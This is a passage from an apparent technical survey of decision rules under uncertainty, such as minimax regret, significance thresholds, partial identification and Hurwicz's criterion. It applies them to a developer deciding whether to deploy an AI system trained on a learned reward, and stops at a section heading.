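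The choice of $q$ illustrates the search. Suppose the master problem starts without constraints, and its first solution is full deployment with a largest regret of 0. The adversary finds "badly off", where Keep would have been better by 20, which adds the constraint $20q \le \delta$. The master problem's next solution is $q = 0$. The adversary then finds "accurate", which adds $10(1-q) \le \delta$. The next solution is $q = 1/3$ with $\delta \approx 6.7$. The adversary finds nothing worse, so the search ends without having used "slightly off".

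### Why regret is harder to compute than worst-case value

Suppose each action in each situation has its own range of possible rewards. To apply maximin, one sets every reward to the bottom of its range and solves an ordinary planning problem. Regret compares the policy with an alternative, so it is largest when rewards are low for actions the policy takes more often and high for actions the alternative takes more often. A reward that both collect equally often cancels out. The worst value for one reward therefore depends on the whole alternative policy. With ten situations and five actions in each, there are about 10 million alternatives, even without counting those that randomise.

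Planners usually avoid such lists by working backwards one step at a time. This works for worst-case value when the ranges are independent, but it can exaggerate regret. Suppose a robot can stay outside a room, which is worth 5, or go in and open one of two boxes, each worth anything from 0 to 10. Its policy is to go in and open the left box. The largest possible regret is 10, when the left box is worth 0 and the right one is worth 10. A step-by-step adversary could first set both boxes to 0, so that going in loses 5, and then set the right box to 10, so that opening the left one loses 10. The total is 15, although nothing in the problem is worth more than 10. Regan and Boutilier say that setting the rewards separately at each stage gives the adversary too much power.

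They therefore make the adversary choose one reward for the whole problem, and this step takes the most computation. Their subproblem needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation, and they could solve it exactly only for small problems. Oh and Kim (2012) report in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that Xu and Mannor showed in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

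Several methods reduce the computation required. Regan and Boutilier let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which made the calculation far faster and kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. However, this method can miss the adversary's best reply, so it may understate the policy's largest regret. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to check the final policy with the exact method. Oh and Kim instead list all policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward, since the adversary never needs any others. Their algorithm is orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one, but the list can become very long.

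*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) addresses linked uncertainties in different situations by letting the adversary change its choice only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. Uncertainties about human wishes are often linked, because someone who dislikes long answers in one conversation probably dislikes them in many others.

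### Choosing the next question

The calculation also helps in choosing what to ask the user next. Regan and Boutilier's questions ask "is this action in this situation worth at least $b$?" They can be rephrased as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so that the user needn't think in numbers. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to pick the question. The first picks the reward with the widest remaining range. The second multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy or the adversary's alternative collects that reward, and picks the reward with the highest result. If neither policy ever takes an action, learning its reward can't settle which of the two is better, however wide the range is.

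They tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the second method, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but the remaining questions were needed to prove that it was optimal. By the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about the reward had no bearing on what to do. Asking about the widest range each time cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

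Regan and Boutilier also ran both ways of asking with maximin policies, which had much higher regret under the true reward. The regret-based method soon overtook them on worst-case value as well, even though maximin maximises that value, because it asked better questions. A maximin planner can weight a question only by where its own cautious policy goes, whereas the regret calculation also supplies an alternative policy that might have been much better. In a second test, which allocated computing resources between two servers, the regret-based method asked about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, compared with 68% for the corresponding maximin method, and had almost no regret left after 200 questions.

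In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered every question correctly. With real users, one wrong answer can remove the true reward from $\mathcal{R}$, and the guarantee no longer covers it. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. This is a serious gap for a developer who learns a reward from human comparisons, because raters often contradict each other.

### Chernoff's objection

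The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding a new option can switch its choice from one old option to another. Suppose the developer can choose only between Deploy and Keep, without splitting the users. A colleague then proposes a third option, Reckless, which gives the new system far more autonomy.

| Option | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off | Largest regret without Reckless | Largest regret with Reckless |
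|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 2 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Reckless | 25 | 0 | −40 | – | 40 |

At first, Keep's largest regret is the smallest. Adding Reckless raises the best available value under an accurate reward from 10 to 25, which increases Keep's largest regret to 25. Deploy's largest regret stays at 20, so the developer now chooses Deploy, even though nobody has learned anything new about Deploy, Keep or the reward. Savage compares this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck".

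Under the Bayes criterion or maximin, a new option can replace the old choice but can't make a different old option the best. The maximin developer still keeps the current system. A Bayesian with the earlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 would choose Reckless itself, which averages 21.7.

Letting the developer split users between options doesn't remove the problem. Minimax regret still gives Reckless to about 38% of users and leaves the rest with the current system, for a largest regret of 15.4. Without Reckless on the list, it gave the milder version to a third of users.

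Savage accepted the example but not the conclusion that the rule is worthless. He had claimed only that it is a useful rule of thumb when probabilities are too vague to use, not that it selects the best option. He thought the behaviour was quite natural for a group. For example, a banquet committee that is about to buy chicken may hear that goose is available and compromise on duck.

He also proposed a version of the rule for such groups. Each member calculates how far each option falls short of their own favourite, and the group chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose two reviewers both give "slightly off" a probability of 0.1, but one gives "badly off" 0.02 and the other gives it 0.6. For the first, Keep falls short of Deploy by 8.6. For the second, Deploy falls short of Keep by 8.8. The limited release falls short by 4.0 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so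 they can agree on it without either fearing a large mistake. But ten more reviewers who shared the first one's view would not change the choice, and Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. He also warned that members might misstate their beliefs to influence the result.

Economists later worked out which axioms lead to minimax regret. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, derives a version of the criterion that uses a set of priors and includes Savage's as a special case. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the dependence of a person's choices on the other available options as the sign that the person is choosing under ambiguity. On this view, Chernoff's example illustrates choice under ambiguity.

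In return for letting choices depend on the list of options, minimax regret satisfies the independence axiom in full, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken for their worst-case criterion. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the developer's choice takes effect or some fixed third option replaces it. This halves every regret, so the ranking stays the same. An evaluator who doesn't insist on a single prior can keep either full independence or choices that don't depend on the list of options, but not both. Satisfying the axioms makes minimax regret coherent, but it doesn't make it reasonable for a launch to depend on a colleague's rejected idea.

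Nordbrock tried to fix the minimax regret rule instead, in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974). He gave conditions under which an iterated version of the rule meets eight requirements that no common criterion meets in general. He also gave examples where those conditions do not hold and the iterated version does not meet all eight.

### Who sets the menu?

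A simpler repair is to fix the list of options that count before calculating any regrets. Regan and Boutilier's method does this automatically because it compares each policy with every policy possible in the environment, so none can be added. When a developer submits a system for approval, however, someone has to choose which options to list, and that choice can decide whether the system is approved.

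| Menu | Minimax-regret choice | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, Keep | Keep | 10 |
| Deploy, Limited release, Keep | Limited release | 5 |
| Deploy, Keep, Reckless | Deploy | 20 |

A reviewer who wants to refuse the application can leave out the limited release, and an applicant who wants full deployment can add a bolder plan, such as Reckless, that they never intend to carry out. If Reckless is added to the original three options, Deploy and the limited release tie with a largest regret of 20. If the applicant says Reckless would be worth 26 instead of 25 under an accurate reward, Deploy wins.

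The applicant can't change a minimax-regret verdict by adding just any option. As Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety*, adding a dominated option leaves existing regrets unchanged because it doesn't raise the best value in any state. Minimax regret is more robust than human judgement in this respect. In an experiment they describe, 36% of people chose a good pen over \$6 in cash, but 46% chose it when the offer also included an unattractive pen that almost nobody wanted. To change the minimax-regret verdict, the new option has to be the best one in at least one state, so the reviewer can ask for evidence that it is feasible and would be worth as much as claimed.

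Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models people who prefer a shorter menu because they may later regret passing up any of the options. Reviewers with this preference might leave bold but worthwhile options off the list to reduce their own regret.

The verdict can also depend on timing. If the developer deletes the only copy of the reckless version before the review, the menu shrinks and the verdict returns to Keep, unless options that are no longer available still count. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) studies how far someone whose choices depend on the menu in this way can still act consistently over time.

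The most defensible menu for an approval decision probably contains the options that the applicant could carry out and the reviewer would be willing to approve. If the reviewer would never approve Reckless, refusing Deploy does not forgo Reckless's gain of 25. The reviewer should write the list before seeing the applicant's figures, and should include more testing, because an applicant in a hurry has no reason to suggest it. This prevents the obvious manipulation, but two honest reviewers could still draw up different lists and reach different verdicts on the same evidence, so each should publish the list with the verdict.

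### The price of robustness

Minimax regret makes use of evidence, but learning has to be slower when the learner doesn't know how good the evidence is. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) measures how much slower. In its basic model, a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at first. The learner sees $n$ independent signals, each of which points to the right answer with the same probability $\pi$. The learner knows only that $\pi$ lies between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1. Before seeing the signals, they have to decide what they will believe after each possible result. Their regret is the average squared difference between this belief and that of an observer who sees the same signals and knows $\pi$.

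With a single signal, the observer assigns probability $\pi$ to the answer the signal points to. If the learner assigns that answer probability $a$, the largest regret is the greater of $(1-a)^2$, for a perfect signal, and $(a-\tfrac12)^2$, for a useless one. The two are equal at $a = 3/4$, so the learner should assign the answer that probability. A maximin learner would ignore the signal, because in the worst case it is useless.

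One might hope that a large sample would settle the matter, but the adversary can choose a weaker signal for a larger sample. In the worst case, the signals are either useless or correct with a probability of about

$$\pi = \frac12 + \frac{0.8}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 10,000 signals this is 50.8%. The expected surplus of correct signals then grows at the same rate as the random variation in their number, so the learner can never reliably tell weak evidence from noise. Che and colleagues prove that the largest regret stays above zero even with unlimited data.

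Real raters don't become less reliable when a developer hires more of them. If $\pi$ is fixed above 1/2, the learner eventually finds the right answer, but the average squared error shrinks only in proportion to $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, where $C$ is larger for more reliable signals. For the observer who knows $\pi$, the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-Dn}$ for some positive $D$. To double the exponent, the observer needs at most about twice as many signals, while the learner needs four times as many. Che and colleagues call this difference the price of robustness.

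Suppose 60 of 100 signals point to the same answer. An observer who knows that each signal is right 60% of the time would be 99.97% sure of it. The minimax-regret learner would be about 88% sure, according to Che and colleagues' large-sample formula, and 99.98% sure if 600 of 1,000 signals agreed. A developer who minimises the largest regret therefore gives up considerable confidence with a hundred judgements, but a negligible amount with thousands of equally good ones.

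This holds only if the signals are independent and right at least half the time. Raters who share a blind spot violate both assumptions. If most of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the learner becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the sample grows. Minimax regret doesn't protect against this because $\pi$ lies outside the range it covers.

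## Deciding from a finite sample of test results

In economics, treatment choice is the problem of a planner who sees noisy trial results and must give a population either a new treatment or the old one. The planner picks a rule in advance, such as "switch if the new treatment did better in the trial", and economists follow Wald in judging the rule by its average performance over possible samples. The econometrician Charles Manski has worked on the problem since about 2000, mostly using minimax regret as the criterion.

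A developer deciding whether to deploy a newly trained system is in nearly the same position. The new system corresponds to the new treatment, the current system to the old one, and a set of rated test conversations to the trial.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A medical trial can record the outcome the planner cares about, such as patient survival. Nobody observes the true reward, so a test of a learned reward records people's ratings or another model's scores instead.

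Test conditions can also differ from real use, because test raters are not the system's users and users will ask things that no test included. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) distinguishes internal validity, whether findings are credible for the people in the study, from external validity, whether they carry over to the people the planner will treat. Manski complains that researchers working with experiments rarely assess external validity in numbers, and suggests that they look where answers are easier to find.

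Developers often choose a system because of its test score, which biases that score upward. If someone tests 20 systems that are all as good as the current one, the largest of the 20 estimated improvements is on average 1.9 standard errors above zero. A fresh test of the chosen system removes this bias.

The usual calculations assume that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true gain, which is a poor approximation for rare disasters. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000.

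### The basic case

Suppose none of these problems arises. Let $\theta$ be the true gain from deploying rather than keeping the current system, and let the test give an estimate that is normal around $\theta$ with standard error $\sigma$. The developer deploys if the estimate exceeds $c\sigma$. Regret, the shortfall from the best option in that state, then averages

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = \begin{cases} \theta\;\Phi(c - \theta/\sigma) & \text{if } \theta > 0,\\[2pt] |\theta|\;\Phi(-c - |\theta|/\sigma) & \text{if } \theta < 0, \end{cases}$$

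where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. Each line multiplies the cost of a mistake by its probability.

With $c = 0$, the developer deploys whenever the estimate is positive. Regret is small when the true gain or loss is near zero, because a mistake then loses little, and when it is large, because the estimate then rarely has the wrong sign. Regret peaks at about $0.17\sigma$, when the true gain or loss is about $0.75\sigma$ and the developer errs 23% of the time. No other rule has a lower maximum regret.

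Researchers more often require statistical significance. At the one-sided 5% level, a system no better than the current one has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, which means $c = 1.645$. Regret is now largest when the true gain is about $1.46\sigma$. The developer rejects such a system 57% of the time, so the regret is about $0.84\sigma$, five times the previous maximum. The largest regret from wrongly accepting a harmful system falls to $0.008\sigma$.

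Suppose the limited release is no longer an option in the running example, and the test estimates the gain with a standard error of 10.

| Rule | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without testing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep without testing | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Deploy if the estimate is positive | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Deploy if the estimate is significant | 7.4 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 7.4 |

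Requiring statistical significance loses most of the test's potential value. By contrast, a Bayesian with the earlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 would deploy unless the estimate fell below about −15.7, because that prior strongly favours the new system.

The potential harm of 20 adds little regret under either testing rule, because the test would almost certainly detect it. In the basic case, the errors that matter are modest ones the test can't resolve. This no longer holds if a test can miss a disaster.

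### Manski's case against significance thresholds

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects to using significance tests to choose treatments. By convention, researchers allow a 5% chance of adopting an inferior treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a clinically important improvement, but the theory of testing does not justify either number or the difference between them. The convention also does not account for how serious each mistake would be. It was designed for comparing two treatments, but doctors often choose among several.

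One of Manski's examples is an early COVID-19 trial in China. It gave 99 patients the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir along with standard care and gave 100 patients standard care only. Within 28 days, 19 patients in the drug group and 25 in the other group had died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. Because the interval included zero, the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit, and American treatment guidelines described the findings as negative. Manski considers the result suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs. Requiring statistical significance puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. That could be reasonable where standard care is known to work well, but in early 2020 no standard treatment for COVID-19 had notably good results.

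The much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. This result doesn't justify the threshold, which would also have rejected an effective drug with the same early results. But it does show how weak the early evidence was, with an estimated benefit only about one standard error above zero.

Regret can also be used to decide how large a test should be. The MSLT-II trial compared removing the lymph nodes of certain melanoma patients with keeping the nodes under observation. Its designers regarded a five-percentage-point difference in survival as meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.17 gives an acceptable regret of 0.0085. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients, rather than the 1,939 enrolled, would have been enough to keep the largest regret at that level, if the swelling that surgery can cause reduces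 a patient's welfare by a fifth.

The saving can be even greater in the basic case. Suppose the measured gain varies between test conversations with a standard deviation of 50, in the units of the developer's table, and the developer wants the largest regret to be at most 0.5. The developer needs about 290 conversations if a positive estimate is enough for deployment, and about 7,000 if the estimate must also be statistically significant.

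### If false acceptance costs more

A cautious developer may think that accepting a bad system is worse than rejecting a good one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, considers a planner who multiplies the regret from false acceptance by a weight before finding the maximum regret. The best threshold makes the maximum weighted regret from false acceptance equal to the maximum unweighted regret from false rejection.

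| Weight on false acceptance | Deploy if the estimate exceeds | Equivalent one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | $0.41\sigma$ | 34% |
| 10 | $0.85\sigma$ | 20% |
| 102 | $1.64\sigma$ | 5% |
| 970 | $2.33\sigma$ | 1% |

The usual significance levels therefore require enormous weights on false acceptance. The weights would be smaller if every false acceptance did the same harm, however bad the system. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) explains that a 5% test would then correspond to a weight of 19 and a 1% test to a weight of 99. Regret requires larger weights because it counts accepting a very slightly harmful system as almost no loss, and these are the harmful systems a test is most likely to accept. On deaths alone, the COVID-19 result would have favoured the drugs unless false acceptance counted about 15 times as much as false rejection.

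A developer should also avoid counting the same harm twice by putting extra weight on false acceptance. The value of −20 for a badly off reward already makes false acceptance worse than forgoing a gain of 10. Extra weight makes sense if the values leave out some harm, such as damage to people who never use the system, though adding that harm to the values would be clearer. It also makes sense if the developer minds a loss more than an equal missed gain.

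### When the applicant knows more than the reviewer

Tetenov's 2014 paper offers a better defence of strict tests. Suppose a company knows that its product is worthless but would profit from approval. The reviewer announces a rule, and the company then decides whether to pay for a trial. If the trial costs \$5 million and approval would bring a profit of \$100 million, the trial is worth running only if the product has more than a 5% chance of passing. A test at the 5% level, which passes a worthless product at most 5% of the time, therefore deters the company from applying. In general, the reviewer should set the level at the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit from approving a worthless product.

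This makes testing useful even to a maximin reviewer. If nature alone picked the state, such a reviewer would reject everything, as the maximin developer did earlier. When the rule deters companies from submitting harmful products, the reviewer's lowest value is zero and good products can still be approved. Tetenov argues that pessimism is reasonable here, because anyone can produce an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals and nobody sees the ones the rule deters.

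For learned rewards, the argument applies to an outside reviewer who examines other companies' systems. But testing a language model can be very cheap. If an evaluation costs \$5,000 and approval is worth \$50 million, deterring bad applicants requires a test at the 0.01% level, which means the estimate must be at least 3.7 standard errors above zero. That threshold would also reject many good systems. Charging a large fee for each submission would deter bad applicants while losing less of the benefit from good systems. A developer deciding about its own system has nobody to deter, so the argument gives it no reason to require statistical significance.

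### When the test can miss what matters

In the basic case, a large enough test would reveal the true gain. Montiel Olea and colleagues study cases where it would not. Suppose the test measures a gain of $\mu$ among raters, again with standard error $\sigma$, and the gain among users could be anything from $\mu - k$ to $\mu + k$. If $|\mu| < k$, even unlimited testing would not show whether users would gain or lose.

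One could start by discarding dominated rules. In the basic case, this leaves only rules with a simple threshold, because Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 that all others are dominated. Under partial identification, it eliminates no rules, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible, even one that deploys only after terrible test results.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a rule $d'$ dominates another rule $d$. At some values of $\mu$, users might either gain or lose. If they would gain, $d'$ must deploy at least as often as $d$ on average over the possible samples, or it would do worse. If they would lose, $d'$ must deploy at most as often as $d$. The test results have the same distribution in both cases, so at each such $\mu$ the two rules must deploy equally often on average. These values of $\mu$ include a whole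 range, and the normal distribution is complete, meaning that any function of the data that averages to zero for every $\mu$ in such a range is zero almost everywhere. The difference between $d'$ and $d$ is such a function, so the two rules are the same almost everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that $d'$ dominates $d$.

The conclusion can fail without completeness. Suppose the test's error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and $k = 1$. A test result above 2 then means that users would certainly gain, and one below −2 means that they would certainly lose. A rule that deploys above 2, keeps the current system below −2 and tosses a coin in between therefore dominates always tossing a coin.

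Nearly everyone agrees that dominated options should be rejected, but that principle can't exclude silly rules. The developer needs a stronger criterion to separate them from sensible ones. Maximin is unsuitable because it ignores the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that it permits keeping the status quo whatever the test result, provided that the status quo's lowest value can occur in a state where the new option is no better. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin accepts them all.

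Minimax regret does use the data, and the rule it gives depends on how $k$ compares with the sampling error. If $k$ is below about $1.25\sigma$, the developer should deploy whenever the estimate is positive, as before. Above that, the largest regret cannot be less than $k/2$, because when $\mu$ is zero users might gain or lose $k$, and the best hedge is to deploy with probability 1/2. With $k = 5$ the largest regret is 2.5, and more testing of the same kind will not reduce it.

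More testing can even increase the largest regret of a simple threshold rule. With $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 2$, deploying whenever the estimate is positive has a largest regret of about 2.8. With a hundred times as much data, $\sigma$ falls to 0.2 and the largest regret rises to 4.5. If the gain among raters is slightly negative, the developer rejects the system almost every time after the bigger test, even though users might gain nearly 5. After the smaller test, the developer deploys more often in this case because the estimate is noisier, which happens to limit the regret.

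One minimax-regret rule restores this hedge by adding random noise to the estimate until the total standard error is about $0.8k$, then calling for deployment if the result is positive. With $k = 5$, $\sigma = 2$ and an estimate of 3, the probability of deployment is 81%.

Another rule increases the probability of deployment in a straight line. For an estimate $Y$ between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, it deploys with probability

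$$\frac{Y + \rho}{2\rho}, \qquad \text{where } \rho > 0 \text{ solves } \rho = k\big(1 - 2\,\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\big).$$

This rule never deploys when the estimate is below $-\rho$ and always deploys when it is above $\rho$. In the example $\rho$ is 4.93, so an estimate of 3 gives an 80% probability of deploying, about the same as under the noise rule. An estimate of 5 gives 100%, compared with 93% under the noise rule. Any mixture of the two rules also minimises the largest regret, so there are infinitely many solutions.

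Every such rule whose probability of deployment rises with the estimate must randomise for some results. A developer could avoid explicit randomisation by letting, say, the sixth decimal place of the estimate decide, but that digit is effectively random.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule because, as they prove, it randomises over a narrower range of estimates than any other minimax-regret rule whose probability follows a symmetric S-shaped curve. Since $\rho$ is always less than $k$, the straight-line rule never randomises when the whole interval from $Y - k$ to $Y + k$ lies on one side of zero, whereas the noise rule randomises after every result. In an example with realistic numbers, the straight-line rule also had lower worst-case regret at almost every fixed value of $\mu$, although the two rules have the same overall maximum regret.

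The straight-line rule also gives the largest $k$ for which full deployment is recommended. With $\sigma = 2$, an estimate of 4 supports full deployment for any $k$ up to about 4.2, and an estimate of 1 for any $k$ up to about 2.6. The obvious alternative is to require that users could not lose if the estimate were exactly right, which would set the limits at 4 and 1. The test data don't reveal $k$, so someone has to judge how much worse the system could be for users than for raters. For a learned reward that nobody has tried outside the laboratory, $k$ may be large.

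In all these results, the probability of deployment can instead be read as the share of users who get the new system, if one user's access doesn't affect another. Manski reports that proposals to split people between treatments are controversial because they seem to violate equal treatment of equals. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but concedes that people end up with different ones. The objection seems weaker for a chatbot than for a cancer drug, but it still applies if the chatbot gives medical advice.

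### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Developers may also have to choose among several systems using old records that they can't add to. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse a simple version, in which option $i$ has $n_i$ independent past results with an average of $\hat\mu_i$. They consider rules that choose the option with the highest

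$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the rule optimistic, because it raises the scores of options with few results the most. A negative $\alpha$ makes it pessimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ makes it neutral. Suppose system A averages 0.60 over 10,000 conversations and system B averages 0.65 over 100. With $\alpha = -1$, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.55, so the pessimistic rule chooses A. The neutral and optimistic rules choose B.

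Pessimism is popular in this field because a policy optimised on old data tends to choose options whose value the data overstate. But Xiao and colleagues prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal for regret, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the magnitude of $\alpha$ is not too large. Each rule's worst-case regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of results for the least-tested option, and no rule's can shrink faster. A pessimistic rule may miss that option if it is far better than its results suggest, and an optimistic rule may choose it if it is far worse.

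"Optimal" is a loose standard here, since it ignores constant factors. The earlier regrets of $0.17\sigma$ and $0.84\sigma$ both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this standard would not distinguish a zero threshold from a significance test either, although the fivefold difference in regret matters to a developer.

In simulations with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when the records contained many results for a good option and few for the others. The optimistic rule did best when the good options had few results and the rest had many, because there was then enough data to identify the bad ones. With two options, each rule did better in half of the cases. As the number of options grew, and the simulation chose at random which ones had plenty of data, the pessimistic rule did better in almost all cases. This supports using the pessimistic rule in practice, but the argument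 depends on how the records were produced. If past developers tested familiar designs heavily and a promising new one hardly at all, the pessimistic rule will keep choosing the familiar designs.

Xiao and colleagues show that no rule comes close to the best possible result in every problem. For any rule, there are problems in which another minimax-optimal rule has far less regret, and the ratio of their regrets grows without limit as data accumulate.

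They do find a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the regret in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, even for someone who knows which option is best. The pessimistic rule then stays within a logarithmic factor of the difficulty, and the other two do not. The reason is a short chain of inequalities. Suppose every true value lies within $b_i$ of its estimate, and the pessimist chooses the option with the highest lower limit $\hat\mu_i - b_i$. Writing $\mu^*$ for the best option's value and $b^*$ for its margin of error, one has

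$$\text{value of the choice} \;\ge\; \text{its lower limit} \;\ge\; \text{the best option's lower limit} \;\ge\; \mu^* - 2b^*.$$

The pessimist therefore loses at most $2b^*$, which is small if the best option has been tested well. If it has hardly been tested, the loss can be large, but the difficulty is then large too, so the loss counts for little under the criterion. Because the criterion discounts exactly the mistake that pessimists make, it describes when pessimism works but gives no independent reason to be pessimistic.

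### Penalising bad luck in the sample

All these results concern regret averaged over the samples a test might draw. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to look only at the average and suggest also looking at quantiles, such as the median. They suspect Wald used the average partly because statisticians of the time habitually summarised distributions by their means. In the basic case, deploying on any positive estimate has a median regret of zero in every state, because the developer is right more than half the time whenever the options differ. Under the 5% test, the developer misses any gain below $1.645\sigma$ more than half the time, so the median regret can be as high as $1.645\sigma$.

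Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) worry in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* that, under a threshold rule, a small chance difference in the data can reverse the decision. Suppose a success counts as 1, a failure as −1 and the status quo as 0, and a treatment succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times. The average is just above 0, so a planner who follows it treats everybody. If one success had been a failure, the same planner would treat nobody.

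They propose to minimise the average of squared regret. In each state, this equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret across samples, so it penalises rules whose results depend heavily on luck. In the basic case with standard error $\sigma$, the rule with the smallest worst case gives the new treatment to a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.46\,Y/\sigma}}$$

of the population, where $Y$ is the estimate. With 100 successes and 99 failures the share is 54%, and if one outcome switches it falls only to 46%. An estimate of one standard error gives 92%, and an estimate that is just significant at the 5% level gives 98%. The share is also the posterior probability that the treatment helps, for someone who thought beforehand that its effect was either $1.23\sigma$ or $-1.23\sigma$ with equal chances.

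This stability comes with higher average regret. Kitagawa and colleagues simulated a treatment with a true gain of 1 and a standard error of 1. The zero threshold had an average regret of 0.16, but it lost the entire gain in 16% of samples. Their rule had an average regret of 0.21, but it lost more than 95% of the gain in only 1.4% of samples. A developer who makes many small launches may reasonably prefer the lower average, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel. For a single large launch, protection against an unlucky test matters more. That protection requires splitting the users, because a lottery that gives the system to everyone or no one would restore the variance.

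Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu had already combined this criterion with partial identification in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023). As in the example with raters and users, the effects in the tested population and the population to be treated can differ by at most $k$. Under average regret, splitting is necessary only when $k$ exceeds about $1.25\sigma$. Under squared regret, the planner always splits, and a larger $k$ moves the share closer to one half. The formula has the same form, with a smaller number in place of 2.46, so the same test result justifies a smaller release when the test is less representative of real use.

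## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Maximin doesn't use what the developer knows about how likely each column of the table is, and the Bayes criterion requires exact probabilities. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many rules in between. Each has at least one adjustable parameter, and changing it moves the developer's choice from Deploy to Limited release and, under most of the rules, on to Keep. Choosing a rule therefore does little to determine the decision until someone sets its parameters, and the rules differ in what evidence could help set them.

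### Weighing the best case against the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest values. If $h$ is the weight on the lowest value, the score is

$$h \min_{s} w(c,s) + (1-h) \max_{s} w(c,s).$$

Deploying scores $10 - 30h$, the limited release scores $5 - 9h$, and keeping the current system scores 0. The developer therefore deploys if $h$ is below 0.24, chooses the limited release if $h$ is between 0.24 and 0.56, and keeps the current system if $h$ is higher. At $h = 1$ the rule is maximin.

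The "slightly off" column does not affect these scores. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of Hurwicz's argument for looking only at the extremes, based on four conditions. Preferences must be transitive, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high. Preferences must also stay the same when states are relabelled, or when two states are merged in which each option being compared has the same payoff.

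One option is worth 10, 10 and −20 in three states, and another is worth −20, −20 and 10. Each has the same value in the first two states, so those states can be merged, which leaves (10, −20) and (−20, 10). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so the two options are equally good. Relabelling the original three states also turns the second option into 10, −20 and −20. Deploy, worth 10, 2 and −20, is at least as good as that and no better than the first option, so it is exactly as good as both, and its value of 2 in the middle state doesn't affect its ranking.

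The merging condition is attractive here because the developer made up the columns, and splitting "badly off" into ten kinds of bad shouldn't change the verdict. But the argument implies that 10, 10, −20 is no better than 10, −20, −20, although the first dominates the second. Strictly preferring the dominating option contradicts the other conditions. Johan Gustafsson, who independently found much the same result, presents it as an impossibility theorem.

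It is hard to say what would justify a particular $h$. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), which applies the rule to treatment choice, treats the weights as degrees of optimism for the user to choose. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a proposal to interpret the weight as the decision-maker's own probability of an unfavourable outcome. That interpretation works in the original table, where "badly off" is the worst column for both new options. It fails if the current system does harm, so that Keep is worth −12 when the reward is accurate. The same $h$ would then have to be the probability of "badly off" for Deploy and of "accurate" for Keep.

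A weight of one half is better justified when there are only two options and the rule is applied to the difference between them. According to *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, it then leads to the same choice as minimax regret. Deploying instead of keeping the current system could change the value by anything from −20 to 10. The midpoint is −5, so the developer keeps the current system.

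### A limited set of priors

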